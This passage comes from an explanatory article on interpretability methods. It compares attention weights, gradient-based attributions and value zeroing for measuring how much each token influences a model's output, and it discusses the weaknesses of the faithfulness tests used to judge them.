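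The AT2 result is the best evidence so far that attention weights contain a lot of information about influence. It also supports much of Bastings and Filippova's case, because the method needs thousands of interventions to find out which weights to rely on. The gradient method it outperformed was a weak baseline, since it summed the absolute values of the gradient, which measures sensitivity. AT2 also has an advantage over methods without its training, because it is trained to predict the effect of removing tokens and the tests also remove tokens.

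### No consistent winner

Without learned coefficients, which measure does best depends on the task. Huang and Chan removed the highest-ranked tokens from a text in steps of 5% and recorded how often the model's answer changed. If the ranking is good, the answer changes early, so a higher score is better. They also started with no tokens and added the highest-ranked ones first. In that test, a good ranking restores the answer early, so a lower score is better. The table shows results for the smaller Llama model on film reviews and on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), using attention from the last layer.

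| Method | Reviews, removing | Questions, removing | Reviews, adding | Questions, adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.257 | 0.239 | 0.085 | 0.189 |
| Gradient × input | 0.193 | 0.296 | 0.129 | 0.101 |
| Value zeroing | 0.262 | 0.249 | 0.083 | 0.190 |
| Random order | 0.177 | 0.229 | 0.172 | 0.209 |

Attention was clearly better than gradient × input on the reviews but clearly worse on the questions, where it barely improved on a random order. Mistral, another open model, showed the same pattern. Developers should therefore be aware that a method that works on one task may not work on another.

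Nourbakhsh and colleagues found a large advantage for attention in an indirect test on translation. They computed importance maps from a trained translation model and multiplied them into the attention scores of a smaller "student" model during both training and testing. They reasoned that a map should help the student if it describes how the first model translates. On German-to-English translation, the student scored 25.8 BLEU without any map.

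| Map | In the student's encoder | In the student's cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 45.8 | 25.6 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 24.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 26.1 |

The very large gains in the encoder do not measure faithfulness, because the maps came from a run in which the first model already had the correct translation, so they gave the student information about the answer. Attention maps may simply pass on more of that information in a form that another Transformer can easily use. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the maps that helped most were also those that a separate Transformer could best learn to reproduce. The ranking also changes in cross-attention, which seems the natural place for the maps because both link source words to output words. There, integrated gradients helped slightly and attention did not help. Nourbakhsh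 and colleagues suspect that the fixed maps interfered with the student's predictions whenever its translation departed from the reference.

Their gradient maps also had a weakness. To get one number per word, they took the length of the gradient vector, which discards the sign that Ding and colleagues found so useful for alignment.

### How far saliency can serve as the standard

Papi and colleagues call their saliency maps a "silver reference" because no gold reference exists. Bastings and Filippova do not endorse any one saliency method, and they acknowledge that some are unreliable or give unintuitive results.

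Methods can score similarly on a test and still explain a network differently. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared gradients, integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, on neural networks that plan delivery routes. Changing the single location that a method ranked highest altered the network's decision about half the time, and the three methods' averages were within 0.02 of one another. Yet the methods highlighted different kinds of features, so a developer could choose any of the three, cite nearly the same score, and give a different explanation of the network. For one type of network, part of the pattern also appeared when the weights were random, so that part came from the architecture, not from training.

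The tests can be faulty too. Huang and Chan examined an existing measure that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, then checks how well the prediction is preserved. On film reviews, random importance scores got 0.132, integrated gradients 0.089 and attention 0.052. The random scores did best because they were larger on average, and so kept about 80 words, while the other two methods kept 17 or 18.

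Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, lowers the expected share from 0.50 to 0.36 without changing their order. Random scores then came last on this measure for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But on the companion measure, which removes the important words, attention got 0.416 and random scores got 0.377, slightly ahead of gradient × input (0.372) and integrated gradients (0.366). Either these gradient methods were no better than chance at finding words whose removal matters, or they were better and the measure could not detect it.

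Even a perfect measurement of each word's influence would be an incomplete explanation. Suppose a review contains both *brilliant* and *superb*, and either word is enough for the model to call it favorable. A method that removes one word at a time gives both a score of zero, because neither removal changes the result, although the model relied on them. Bastings and Filippova accept that a list of scores, one per word, is an explanation only in a very narrow sense. One of Huang and Chan's reviews contains the phrase "very little positive". The model correctly judged the review unfavorable, and several methods highlighted *positive*. That word may well have mattered a great deal, but only in combination with *little*, and separate scores for each word, including attention weights, cannot express the combination.
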